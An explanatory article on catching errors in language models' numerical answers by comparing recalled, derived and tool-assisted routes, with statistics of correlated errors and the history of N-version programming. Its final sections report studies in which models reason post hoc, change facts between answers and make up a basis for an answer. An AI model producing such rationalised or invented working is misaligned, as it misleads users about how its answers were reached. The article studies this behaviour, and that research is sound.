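# Catching quantitative errors by asking models the same question through different routes

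## Three ways a model can produce a number, and how the number goes wrong

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write text by training on a large amount of it. People ask these models for quantities such as a town's population, a loan balance or a drug dose. A model can state the figure directly, as it would a name or a date, work it out in writing from other quantities, or use a tool such as a calculator, a program, a database or a search engine. Cross-checking means getting the same quantity in more than one of these ways and comparing the results.

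Checking a number by a second route is older than language models. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a test of language models on medical physics calculations, notes that professional guidance in radiotherapy calls for a second calculation of the treatment machine's beam setting before treatment, using an independent algorithm and independent data. A single language model doesn't provide this independence by default, because its memory, its written working and the programs it writes all come from the same training.

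### One quantity by three routes

Suppose a user asks a model for the population density of Canada, and the model answers 4.4 people per square kilometre. In a fresh conversation the user asks for the population and the area, gets 40 million people and 10 million square kilometres, and has the model divide: 4.0. Finally a program looks up 39,742,430 people and 9,984,670 square kilometres and returns 3.98. (The model's answers are invented for the example; the looked-up figures are real.)

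Two of the answers agree to within 1%, and the third, the density the model recalled, is about 10% higher. The recalled figure is right under the World Bank's *Metadata Glossary*, which defines population density as midyear population divided by land area, excluding inland water. Canada has roughly 9 million square kilometres of land, which gives 4.4 people per square kilometre. The other two answers are too low on that definition because both used Canada's total area of 9.98 million square kilometres, which includes lakes and rivers. If a user wanted density over total area, those two would be right and the recalled figure would be wrong. The disagreement shows that the answers cannot all be right for one reading of the question, but it does not show which to discard.

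A *route* is a way of getting a model to produce an answer, whether by recall, derivation, a tool or a rewritten question. In the example, 4.4 is a *recalled answer*, which the model gives without written working or tools. The 4.0 is a *derived answer*, worked out in writing from other quantities, and the 3.98 is a *tool-assisted answer*. The *agreement tolerance* is how close two numbers must be to count as the same answer. Comparing 4.4 with 3.98 raises a *flag*, a warning that two routes disagree, at a tolerance of 5% but not at 15%. Over many questions, a check's *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its *false alarms* are flags on right answers. A *shared error* occurs when every route compared gives the same wrong answer, within the tolerance, so comparing those routes cannot flag it. How often this happens depends on how likely the routes are to err together, as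 well as on how often each errs.

A single model can give conflicting answers even without using a tool. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten small and mid-sized open models to compare pairs, such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two cities has more people, and separately asked for each length or population. The models' direct choices often contradicted their own figures, and choosing by the figures would have been right more often. So when two routes conflict, one can be more accurate on average, but the researchers needed the true values to find out which.

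### How close is close enough

The tolerance for agreement between two answers is hard to set. Suppose an answer can be off by 5% and still be useful, and the true value is 100. Answers of 96 and 104 are both acceptable, but they differ by about 8%, so a 5% agreement tolerance raises a false alarm, while a looser tolerance misses real errors.

Benchmark designers also have to choose a tolerance when they compare a model's answer with a reference. Nusrat set tolerances by changing each problem's inputs by up to 0.05%, recording how far the answer moved, and picking the tightest band that covered nearly all of that movement plus the final rounding. For most kinds of problem, the band was 1%. Even bands this tight can miss errors. In the full beam calibration, graded to 0.5%, checking the final number never caught the omission of either of two small correction factors, and some calibration answers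 from the model GPT-6 Luna contained two errors that offset each other within the band. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of recalled facts, sets an acceptable range for each question. The choice of tolerance can change scores substantially. In *QCBench* (2025), a set of chemistry calculations, loosening the tolerance raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from about 33% correct to about 66%.

A single cut-off also gives a near miss the same mark as an answer with the wrong unit or the wrong power of ten. On the telecommunications problems of *WirelessBench* (2026), GPT-4o's score fell from 68.0% to 51.8% when the graders required a match to within 0.1%, because many of its answers were close but not exact.

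Percentages do not separate the two well either. An estimate 1,000 times too high is off by 99,900%, while one 1,000 times too low is off by 99.9%, which looks barely worse than being 100 times too low (99%). Researchers therefore often use the *order-of-magnitude error*:

*e* = log₁₀(estimate ÷ true value)

The error *e* is +3 for an estimate 1,000 times too high, −3 for one 1,000 times too low, and 0 for a perfect one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses this measure and counts an answer as correct to the order of magnitude when *e* lies between −0.5 and +0.5, a factor of about three either way. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021), a paper on rough estimation, deducts a third of a point for each power of ten of error, so an answer off by a factor of 1,000 scores zero. Logarithms also suit derived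 answers, because the errors in a quotient subtract. The error in a density is the error in the population minus the error in the area, so a model that overstates both tenfold still gets the density exactly right.

An error of a factor of 1,000 can be hard to notice. In her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao compared the water that a proposed Google data centre could use, 5,329,584,000 litres a year, with the residential use of the town of Cerrillos, which a Chilean government document put at about 5.1 million litres. The ratio came to 1,045. In a correction, Hao (2025) traced the error to the document, which had labelled figures in cubic metres as litres. A cubic metre holds 1,000 litres, so the true ratio is 1.045. Repeating the division would not have revealed the error, because the arithmetic was correct. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*,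 exposed it with a different calculation. He divided the town's supposed consumption among its 88,000 residents and got 0.2 litres per person per day, a tenth or less of what an adult needs to drink.

### Where an error enters

Whether a second route helps depends on whether it passes through the step that went wrong.

| Where the error enters | Routes that would repeat it | Routes that could expose it |
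|---|---|---|
| Wrong remembered figure | Recall; a derivation or program that takes the same figure from memory | A lookup in a sound source |
| Misread question | Every route, while the wording stays the same | A rewritten question that spells out the meaning |
| Wrong formula | Derivation, and code that the same model writes | Recall of the final figure; a tool with the right formula built in |
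| Arithmetic slip | Usually none, though a repeated derivation can slip in the same place | A calculator or an executed program |
| Unit or scale slip | Any route with the same conversion or the same mislabelled source | The same quantity in other units; a comparison with a familiar amount |
| Rounding | Any route that rounds at the same step | A route that keeps full precision |

Running a program does not by itself protect against a wrong remembered figure. If the model types Canada's area into the code from memory, the interpreter divides by that number even if it is wrong. Looking up the area avoids relying on the model's memory, but the result then depends on the source, as the Chilean document shows.

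Misreadings are harder to catch because the number may be in the data, in which case a checker that compares the answer with the data finds a match. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, asked models for the net inflow into a category of Indian mutual funds and supplied a data record with a field named "growth", which held the month's change in assets. GPT-4.1 reported that figure as the net inflow, though it was 2.9 times the actual inflow. Over a set of such questions, three models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 when they received one ambiguously named record, and 7 out of 126 when they received every candidate figure with a clear label. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong on 38 of 126 with the ambiguous records, and mostly pointed out the gap or asked for clarification.

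When a model works from a formula, it can make the same mistake repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the same distance correction in 19 of the 20 problems of one type that Nusrat set, and in 14 of 20 when told to reason harder. Asking that model to redo its working would usually produce the same wrong answer. Running code doesn't prevent such mistakes either. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests models on atmospheric science problems that they must answer by running code. The researchers altered single conditions in some of these problems so that the textbook method no longer applied, and predicted the wrong value it would give. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned exactly that value.

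Nusrat's own quality control ran into a shared error of this kind. Two implementations of the benchmark's solutions followed the same written specification, which misstated a rule in the governing report on radiation shielding. The implementations agreed on 60,000 problems to about fifteen decimal places, and a later reading of the report revealed the error.

A code interpreter is the natural remedy for arithmetic slips, because it does the one step that failed. It helps only partly with unit and scale slips, because a program carries out a conversion exactly but the model still has to choose the right one. Rounding errors seldom matter in practice, and a sensible tolerance absorbs most of them, yet they are the most common type in the best-known tally of calculation errors.

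### The ORCA benchmark

That tally comes from *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025). Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, a website of specialised calculators. They wrote 500 everyday questions on subjects from physics and finance to health and sport, each matched to one of the site's calculators. In October 2025 they put the questions to five models through the developers' web interfaces. An answer scored 1 if it matched the calculator's display to the last digit after unit conversion, and 0 otherwise. If a model gave too few decimals, the researchers asked it once for more.

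Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. The team attributed 34.7% of the wrong answers to precision or rounding errors, 33.4% to calculation errors, 13.4% to wrong formulas or methods, 11.8% to wrong assumptions and 4.7% to wrong input values. Refusals, incomplete answers and fabrications together made up about 2%.

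The strict scoring inflates the first of those shares. Asked what $50,000 becomes after 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly, DeepSeek gave $53,890.45 where the calculator shows $53,892.27. That answer is off by 0.003% and counts as a failure. The error labels are not always reliable either. On a question about retirement savings, Herambourg and colleagues trace Grok's error to a slip in one compound-interest term, but the slip accounts for about $48, and Grok's answer was $46,292 too high. The reference answer is also correct only if each year's monthly deposits earn no interest until the year ends, an assumption missing from the question. At least part of what looks like bad arithmetic may be a different reading of the question, which a calculator would not fix.

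Other collections have a different mix of errors. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, sorted by hand 583 competition-style problems that Llama-3.3-70B got wrong. They counted 230 logic errors, 185 misunderstandings of the problem and 61 miscalculations. In 37 cases, the model reached the right result but wrote down a different one. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), wrong formulas became more common as the problems got harder, while the rate of miscalculations stayed about the same. The mix depends as much on the questions and the grading as on the model, so ORCA's finding that two-thirds of errors were in rounding and calculation is not a general estimate of how many errors a calculator would fix.

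ORCA's scores also come from models more than a year old. In October 2026 Nusrat ran twelve models without tools on up to 600 medical physics calculations each, and scores ranged from 33.3% for Gemma 3 27B to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The tolerances, 0.5% to 2%, are far looser than ORCA's, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The four best models had nine of their 2,100 answers marked wrong. Four of the nine followed the shielding report on points that the benchmark had misstated or left open. The other five were real errors. Three were decimal slips that made a dose ten times too large or too small, one omitted a distance correction, and one used a reference temperature of 20 °C, from a different protocol, instead of 22 °C. A program might well have prevented the decimal slips, but it would not have prevented the other two errors if the model had written the same formula and temperature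 into the code. Ran and colleagues likewise found that, for models able to program, executed code and written reasoning scored within about three percentage points of each other.

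## What agreement and disagreement can prove

How well two equally accurate routes check each other depends on whether they make the same errors. If written reasoning and executed code each get 10% of a set of questions wrong, comparing their answers exposes every error if they fail on different questions, and none if they give the same wrong answers to the same questions.

### Error rates and their correlation

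Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of questions that the two routes get wrong. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *r* be the correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 0 when an error on one route makes an error on the other no more likely, and positive when the routes tend to fail on the same questions. Then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + *r* · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. The identity follows from the definition of correlation as the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is P(both wrong) − p₁p₂, and a 0-or-1 score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the identity to pairs of language models that judge the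 same claims.

Suppose the first route is wrong on 10% of questions and the second on 5%. For simplicity, suppose also that right answers always match and that the routes give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

| Correlation *r* | Both wrong | First route's errors caught | Second route's errors caught | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 (lowest possible) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
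| 0 | 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 75% | 51% | 2.7% |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 5% | 50% | 0% | 5.3% |

With no correlation, both routes are wrong on 10% × 5% = 0.5% of questions. On another 9.5%, the first route is wrong and the second is right. The disagreement flags these errors, so the catch rate for the first route's errors is 95%. Both routes are right on 85.5% of questions, so they agree on 86%, and about 0.6% of the agreed answers are wrong (0.5 out of 86). At *r* = 0.3, the correlation term adds nearly two percentage points to the joint errors. The catch rate drops to about 75%, and the share of agreed answers that are wrong rises almost fivefold, to about 2.7%. That is still well below the 10% error rate from using the first route's answers unchecked.

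The top and bottom rows come from the *Fréchet bounds*, which hold whatever the correlation:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two routes cannot both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. They must both be wrong on some questions if their error rates add up to more than 100%. With rates of 10% and 5%, joint errors can lie anywhere from 0% to 5%, and as Gorbett and colleagues point out, the upper end is ten times what independent errors would give. From these rates alone, a user can conclude only that the check catches between half and all of the less accurate route's errors.

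It also matters which answer the user keeps. If the user reports the second route's answer because it is more accurate, and uses the first route as the check, about half of the second route's errors go unflagged at *r* = 0.3 because the first route makes the same ones.

Choosing a second route that works very differently lowers the correlation, but it doesn't always make joint errors less frequent. If the replacement brings *r* down from 0.3 to 0.1 but is wrong on 15% of questions instead of 5%, both routes are wrong together on 2.6% of questions, slightly more than before.

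Estimating *r* means comparing both routes with known answers, which takes many questions if errors are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of research on running several versions of a program side by side, gives figures from reliability testing. For 99% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 4,600 trials without a failure, and for 1 in 10,000, about 46,000. Two routes that are each wrong on 1% of questions would, if independent, both be wrong on 1 in 10,000. Showing with 99% confidence that their joint error rate is no higher than that would take about 46,000 questions without a joint error.

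### When the wrong answers differ

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two routes that both get it wrong always agree. A numerical question has many. If the true value is 250 and the routes give 400 and 90, the check raises a flag even though neither answer is any good. For errors much larger than the agreement tolerance, a miss requires both routes to be wrong and their wrong values to match:

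P(missed error) = P(both wrong) × *m*

Here *m* is the share of joint errors in which the two wrong values lie within the tolerance of each other. The table above uses *m* = 1. If *m* is 0.4 and *r* is still 0.3, the first route's missed errors fall from 2.5% of questions to 1%, the catch rate rises from 75% to 90%, and 1.1% of agreed answers are wrong.

The size of *m* depends on what went wrong. Two arithmetic slips seldom produce the same number, but two routes that use the same wrong formula or the same misremembered figure nearly always do. This happened with Nusrat's benchmark, where two implementations of a misstated rule agreed to fifteen decimal places. The causes that raise *r* therefore tend to raise *m* too. *Software reliability through fault-avoidance and fault-tolerance*, a study of voting among twenty versions of one program, describes the same effect, in which correlated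 failures effectively leave the vote fewer outputs to choose from.

The tolerance affects both kinds of mistake. Take 1,000 questions with the same error rates and *r* = 0.3. In round numbers, both routes are right on 875, only the first is wrong on 75, only the second is wrong on 25, and both are wrong on 25. Suppose an answer counts as right if it is within 3% of the true value, and right answers scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1%. In 10 of the 25 joint errors, both routes give the same wrong figure. The other wrong answers are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between a tenth of the true value and ten times it. These invented assumptions give the following counts.

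| Agreement tolerance | False alarms (out of 900 right answers on the first route) | Missed errors (out of 100 wrong ones) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 446 | 10 |
| 5% | about 25 | 11 |
| A factor of 2 | about 18 | 36 |

With a 1% tolerance, the check flags nearly half of the pairs in which both answers are right, because ordinary scatter makes them differ by more than that. Widening the tolerance to 5% removes almost all of those false alarms and misses about one more error. Widening it further, to a factor of two, removes only seven more false alarms and misses 25 more errors. In most of those 25, the second route was right, but the first route's wrong answer was close enough to match. A wrong answer can also match a right one at narrow tolerances. If the true value is 100, an answer of 104 is wrong by the 3% standard and one of 102 is right, yet they differ by only 2%.

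In this example, the best tolerance is slightly wider than the usual gap between two correct answers, and a user can estimate that gap from questions with known answers. Comparing the routes cannot catch the ten errors that both repeat exactly, whatever the tolerance.

### False alarms and a third route

Most of the remaining false alarms come from the second route's own mistakes. Suppose again that errors are independent, that joint errors always match, and that the first route is wrong on 10% of questions. If the second route is wrong on 5%, the check flags 14% of questions, and about a third of the flags are false alarms. If it is wrong on 30%, the check flags 34%, and four flags in five are false alarms, so someone who looks into every flag would mostly be confirming right answers.

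Most flags also fall on right answers when the first route is very accurate. If it is wrong on only 1% of questions and the second route on 5%, 84% of the flags fall on right answers. A check that suited an older model can therefore produce mostly false alarms with a newer, more accurate one, unless the second route improves too.

A flag also doesn't show which answer to keep. Always switching to the second route's answer is the same as using the second route alone. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, treats two versions of a program as a special case because they can detect a disagreement but cannot form a consensus, so the system must either shut down safely or start some other recovery procedure. For someone questioning a language model, the equivalent is to withhold the number or look it up in a good source.

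A third route allows a majority vote. If three routes are each wrong on 10% of questions, and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on only 2.8%. But the vote only suggests which answer is wrong, because it ignores what the routes have in common. For Canada's population density, the derived and tool-assisted answers would outvote the recalled one, even for a user who wanted density over land. Both used the country's total area, so their agreement was not independent evidence about which area to use.

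### Proving an error without knowing the answer

Measuring error rates and correlations requires an answer key, which a user with a new question doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues therefore ask how much shared error anyone can establish without one. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. Two models judge each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims has made an error, whichever claim is true. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, so they share an error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens, called the *consistency floor*, is a lower bound on the true rate of shared error.

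The shared error rate can be higher than the floor because a model may also reverse its verdicts, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, which leaves its answers consistent. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those pairs they also accept the true claim, which is a visible contradiction, so the floor is 6% while the shared error rate is 10%. In the other 4 both models reverse their verdicts, and without the answers these pairs look the same as ones the models got right.

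No statistic computed from the verdicts alone can recover those four. If both models accept one claim in a pair and reject the other, swapping the labels "true" and "false" changes no verdict but turns a shared error into a shared success, or the reverse. Any higher floor must therefore rest on an assumption about how the models err. The verdicts also give an upper limit, but it hardly helps. If two models accept the same claim on 90 of 100 pairs, the verdicts don't rule out that both are wrong on all 90.

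The floor is least informative for consistent models. A model trained to give opposite verdicts on opposite claims rarely contradicts itself, so nearly all its errors are reversals, and the floor approaches zero no matter how many errors the model shares. On three of the test sets, the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of shared errors in open models' written verdicts, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

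The same logic applies to any group of numbers that must satisfy an equation. If a model gives a country's population, area and density in three separate conversations, and the density does not equal the population divided by the area, at least one figure is wrong. But if the population and density are both ten times too high, the check still passes. A mismatch also proves an error only if the equation is right for those figures. Canada's population divided by its total area does not equal its density over land, although each figure is correct under its own definition. Gorbett and colleagues likewise warn that the guarantee fails for a badly formed pair of claims, in which both are true or both are false.

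### The Knight and Leveson experiment

People trusted agreement between different methods long before anyone measured how often the methods fail together. Avizienis quotes two early examples. In 1834 the writer Dionysius Lardner recommended having separate people do the same calculation, preferably by different methods. Three years later Charles Babbage proposed arranging a complicated formula in two distinct ways and computing both. If both used the same constants and agreed, he wrote, "we may then be quite secure of the accuracy of them all." But if one of those shared constants is wrong, both calculations will contain the error and may still agree.

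Avizienis and his group at the University of California, Los Angeles, turned the idea into a method called *N-version programming*. Separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, the versions run together, and the system uses the majority output. The argument that this would make software very reliable depended on the assumption that versions written independently also fail independently. If they do, each added version reduces the chance that all of them fail together.

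*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, under instructions not to discuss it with one another. The specification described a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening would not filter out the same faults from every program. All 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

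Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on 127 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

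About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and the common ones that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved students from both universities. For example, to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, some programmers checked whether the angle at one point was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers to limited precision, so borderline cases gave different results. A tolerance does not help much when a number feeds into a yes-or-no decision, because a tiny difference near the cut-off can flip the result.

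Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Uneven difficulty can make errors strongly correlated even without a common mistake. Suppose one question in ten is hard. The first route gets 82% of the hard questions and 2% of the rest wrong, the second gets 41% and 1% wrong, and the routes err independently within each group. Their overall error rates are 10% and 5%, but both are wrong on 3.4% of questions, and the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0.44. If those errors are unrelated slips, the wrong values will mostly differ, so comparing the answers will still show that something is wrong.

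The result started a long dispute. Avizienis argued that the experiment measured a casual classroom exercise, without the strict rules of isolation and communication his group used, and that it showed "the pitfalls of premature preoccupation with numerical results". He and his former students also said their own experiments, unlike this one, had produced very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that none of the rival experiments had tested for independence. Counting identical faults could not replace such a test, they wrote, because seemingly unrelated faults could make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed to a study led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. That study, in which one of the critics took part, used twenty programs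 developed by a process close to the one the critics recommended, and it also found that failures were not independent.

One of the objections matters more for numerical answers than it did for the anti-missile programs. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, complained that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the programs' wrong outputs differed, although a vote produces a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system must keep working, and it stops working when most of its versions fail, whether or not their wrong outputs match. That is a fair answer for an aircraft, but Joseph's distinction holds for a check that only needs to flag errors, since two different wrong numbers would still reveal a disagreement.

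The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on the main question. They claimed only that failures were not independent for their particular problem, not that running several versions is useless. In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues wrote that the assumption of independence was untenable, and also that running several versions clearly brought some gain, of disputed size. Experiments may be unable to settle the matter for very high reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible amount of testing could justify assuming independence at that level.

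Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the 1986 specification to coding agents running 23 models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. The other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to draw the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes different. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

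Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of that drop comes from one bad program, which produced 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures and is easily outvoted by two better programs. Voting did not correct for the faults that many programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much overlapping failures reduce the benefit of voting. The study used programs for 224 contest problems from twelve models, many of them small or older, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma 3 12B. A vote among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure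 was below 30%. Telling the models to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution, barely changed how often their programs failed together.

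## Recalled figures against figures worked out from their parts

Many quantities can be calculated with a simple formula from others that a model may also remember. For example, electricity use per person is total use divided by population, and a company's profit margin is its profit divided by its revenue. A user can therefore compare a recalled answer with a calculated one without consulting an outside source.

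### The test, step by step

Suppose a user wants to know a country's electricity use per person in 2023.

1. In a new conversation, ask for the figure directly, stating the year, the definition and the unit. Ask for the number alone.
2. In two more new conversations, ask for the country's total electricity use in 2023 and its population in the middle of that year. Don't mention the first answer.
3. Divide the total by the population with a calculator.
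4. Compare the results, using a tolerance chosen beforehand.

Suppose a model gives 6,800 kilowatt-hours per person, a total of 450 terawatt-hours and a population of 67 million (invented figures). Dividing the total by the population gives about 6,700 kilowatt-hours per person, which differs from the recalled figure by just over 1%.

Asking for the number alone matters because a model that reasons before it answers may do the division itself, and its answer is then a second derivation instead of a recalled figure. Lehmann and colleagues switched reasoning off and told their models to be as brief as possible when collecting the figures.

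All the questions need to use the same date, definition and units. A mismatch can make correct answers appear to conflict, as when one question uses Canada's land area and another uses its total area. If a population grows by 3% a year, a figure two years out of date shifts the derived answer by about 6%. Lehmann and colleagues asked for each city's population "including its metropolitan area", but didn't mention metropolitan areas when they asked which of two cities had more people. Some of the contradictions they counted for cities may come from that difference.

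The tolerance has to allow for scatter in three figures instead of two. If each is typically off by 3% (one standard deviation) and the errors are independent, the gap between the recalled and derived answers has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 3²), or about 5%. A 5% tolerance would then flag about a third of comparisons where nothing is seriously wrong, and a 10% tolerance about 6% of them.

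A mismatch in one formula doesn't show which figure is wrong, but checking a second formula that shares a part with the first sometimes does. Suppose the recalled use per person is twice the figure derived from total use and population, while the recalled population density is half the figure derived from population and area. A population figure double the true value would explain both gaps, and any other explanation needs at least two errors.

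### Evidence from similar tests

Little published research runs this test on factual quantities, and none of the closest studies reports what share of wrong figures the test catches. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) ran an early, related test. They replaced the intermediate steps of a problem with the model's own answers to those steps and checked whether the final answer stayed the same. Several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 did poorly.

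The closest match in form concerns forecasts instead of facts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models in separate queries for the probability of an event A, the probability of B if A happens, and the probability of both. The answers should satisfy

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

The researchers counted a violation only if it was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, had a violation at least that bad on 41% of the question sets based on forecasting websites and 66% of those based on news articles.

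Models that broke the rule more badly also forecast less accurately. The average violation correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 for the website questions and 0.71 for the news questions. A simpler check, whether a model gave the same probability when the question was reworded, had correlations of only 0.57 and 0.13. But these correlations compare a limited selection of whole forecasting systems. As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the link. The result doesn't establish that a particular set of conflicting answers is less accurate than a consistent set.

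When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy other rules of the same kind, the forecasts became more consistent but not reliably more accurate. Adjusting a recalled figure to match the one worked out from its parts could likewise remove the mismatch without correcting the error.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested twelve models on relations in time and space. For every pair in a set, they asked which item came first or how one place lay relative to the other. Consistent answers fit a single order, so the researchers built an overall order from each model's answers and counted the answers that contradicted it, as a percentage of the maximum possible number. On three sets of twenty dated items, GPT-4o scored between 1% and 14%, and DeepSeek-R1 between 1% and 10%. The five models with 7 to 16 billion parameters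 (the adjustable numbers inside a model) all scored at least 23%.

A low score doesn't make the answers true. Experiments by Lin and colleagues also show how deriving an answer can be the less reliable route. When GPT-4o was given the coordinates of objects on an invented map, it made no mistakes about which lay farther east or north. When it was given only each object's position relative to the one before, it got about 72% of the relations wrong. The newer o4-mini got at most 3% wrong. With a weaker model, a long chain of parts would produce many false alarms, so a formula with two or three parts is safer.

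Lehmann and colleagues' comparisons give some indication of how reliable a model's answers are when they agree. The researchers built a simple predictor of each model's choices from surface cues, such as which river or city is better known. When a model's choice matched its own figures but went against the cues, it was usually right. Choices that followed the cues against the figures were right much less often. But these were choices between two items, and a model can rank two rivers correctly while getting both lengths badly wrong.

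### Reasoning that fits an answer already chosen

The comparison is less useful if one answer influences the other. A model may settle on an answer first and then produce working that leads to it, which researchers call *post-hoc reasoning*. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by cutting the written reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. More recently, *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues) found that the reasoning of both ordinary chat models and reasoning models was often post-hoc on analytical and common-sense problems.

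Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found the same behaviour without inserting anything. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", on properties such as release dates and locations. Exactly one question in each pair has the answer yes. Fifteen models each answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step. The researchers flagged a pair if a model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors followed its general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type.

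GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, with 13.5% of pairs flagged, compared with 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.8% without extended reasoning and 0.04% with a small reasoning budget. A much larger budget raised the rate slightly, because the model sometimes made up a basis for an answer where it had previously responded that it lacked the information.

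In about half of the flagged pairs for a typical model, the only pattern was that the model changed the facts between answers. It might give a film one release date when answering the first question and another when answering the reverse, with each date supporting the answer it gave. In other cases, the model changed its argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash said that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When the researchers reversed the question, it said no again in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these replies, it reasoned that places so far apart have no meaningful north–south relation.

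One possible explanation is that a question's wording affects which facts a model recalls, and Arcuschin and colleagues cannot fully exclude this. But they note that some models used the same facts for both questions and still contradicted themselves, and that the models' internal activity showed signs of the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

Ambiguous questions also inflated the early results. The rates ran from 3.2% to 19.6% before the researchers finished removing these questions, and from 0.04% to 13.5% in the final version. Cross-checking loosely defined figures would presumably produce similar false alarms.

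Numbers can shift in the same way. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the Qwen3 models' written reasoning and found many cases in which the model seemed to choose an answer first and produce the figures afterwards. When they asked Qwen3-32B directly for the heights of two mountains, it gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 metres for Grand Colombier. When it reasoned about which was lower, it wrote 1,482 and 1,547 metres. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres. After reasoning, the model correctly chose Mount Davis, but its figure for that mountain was still about 500 metres too high.

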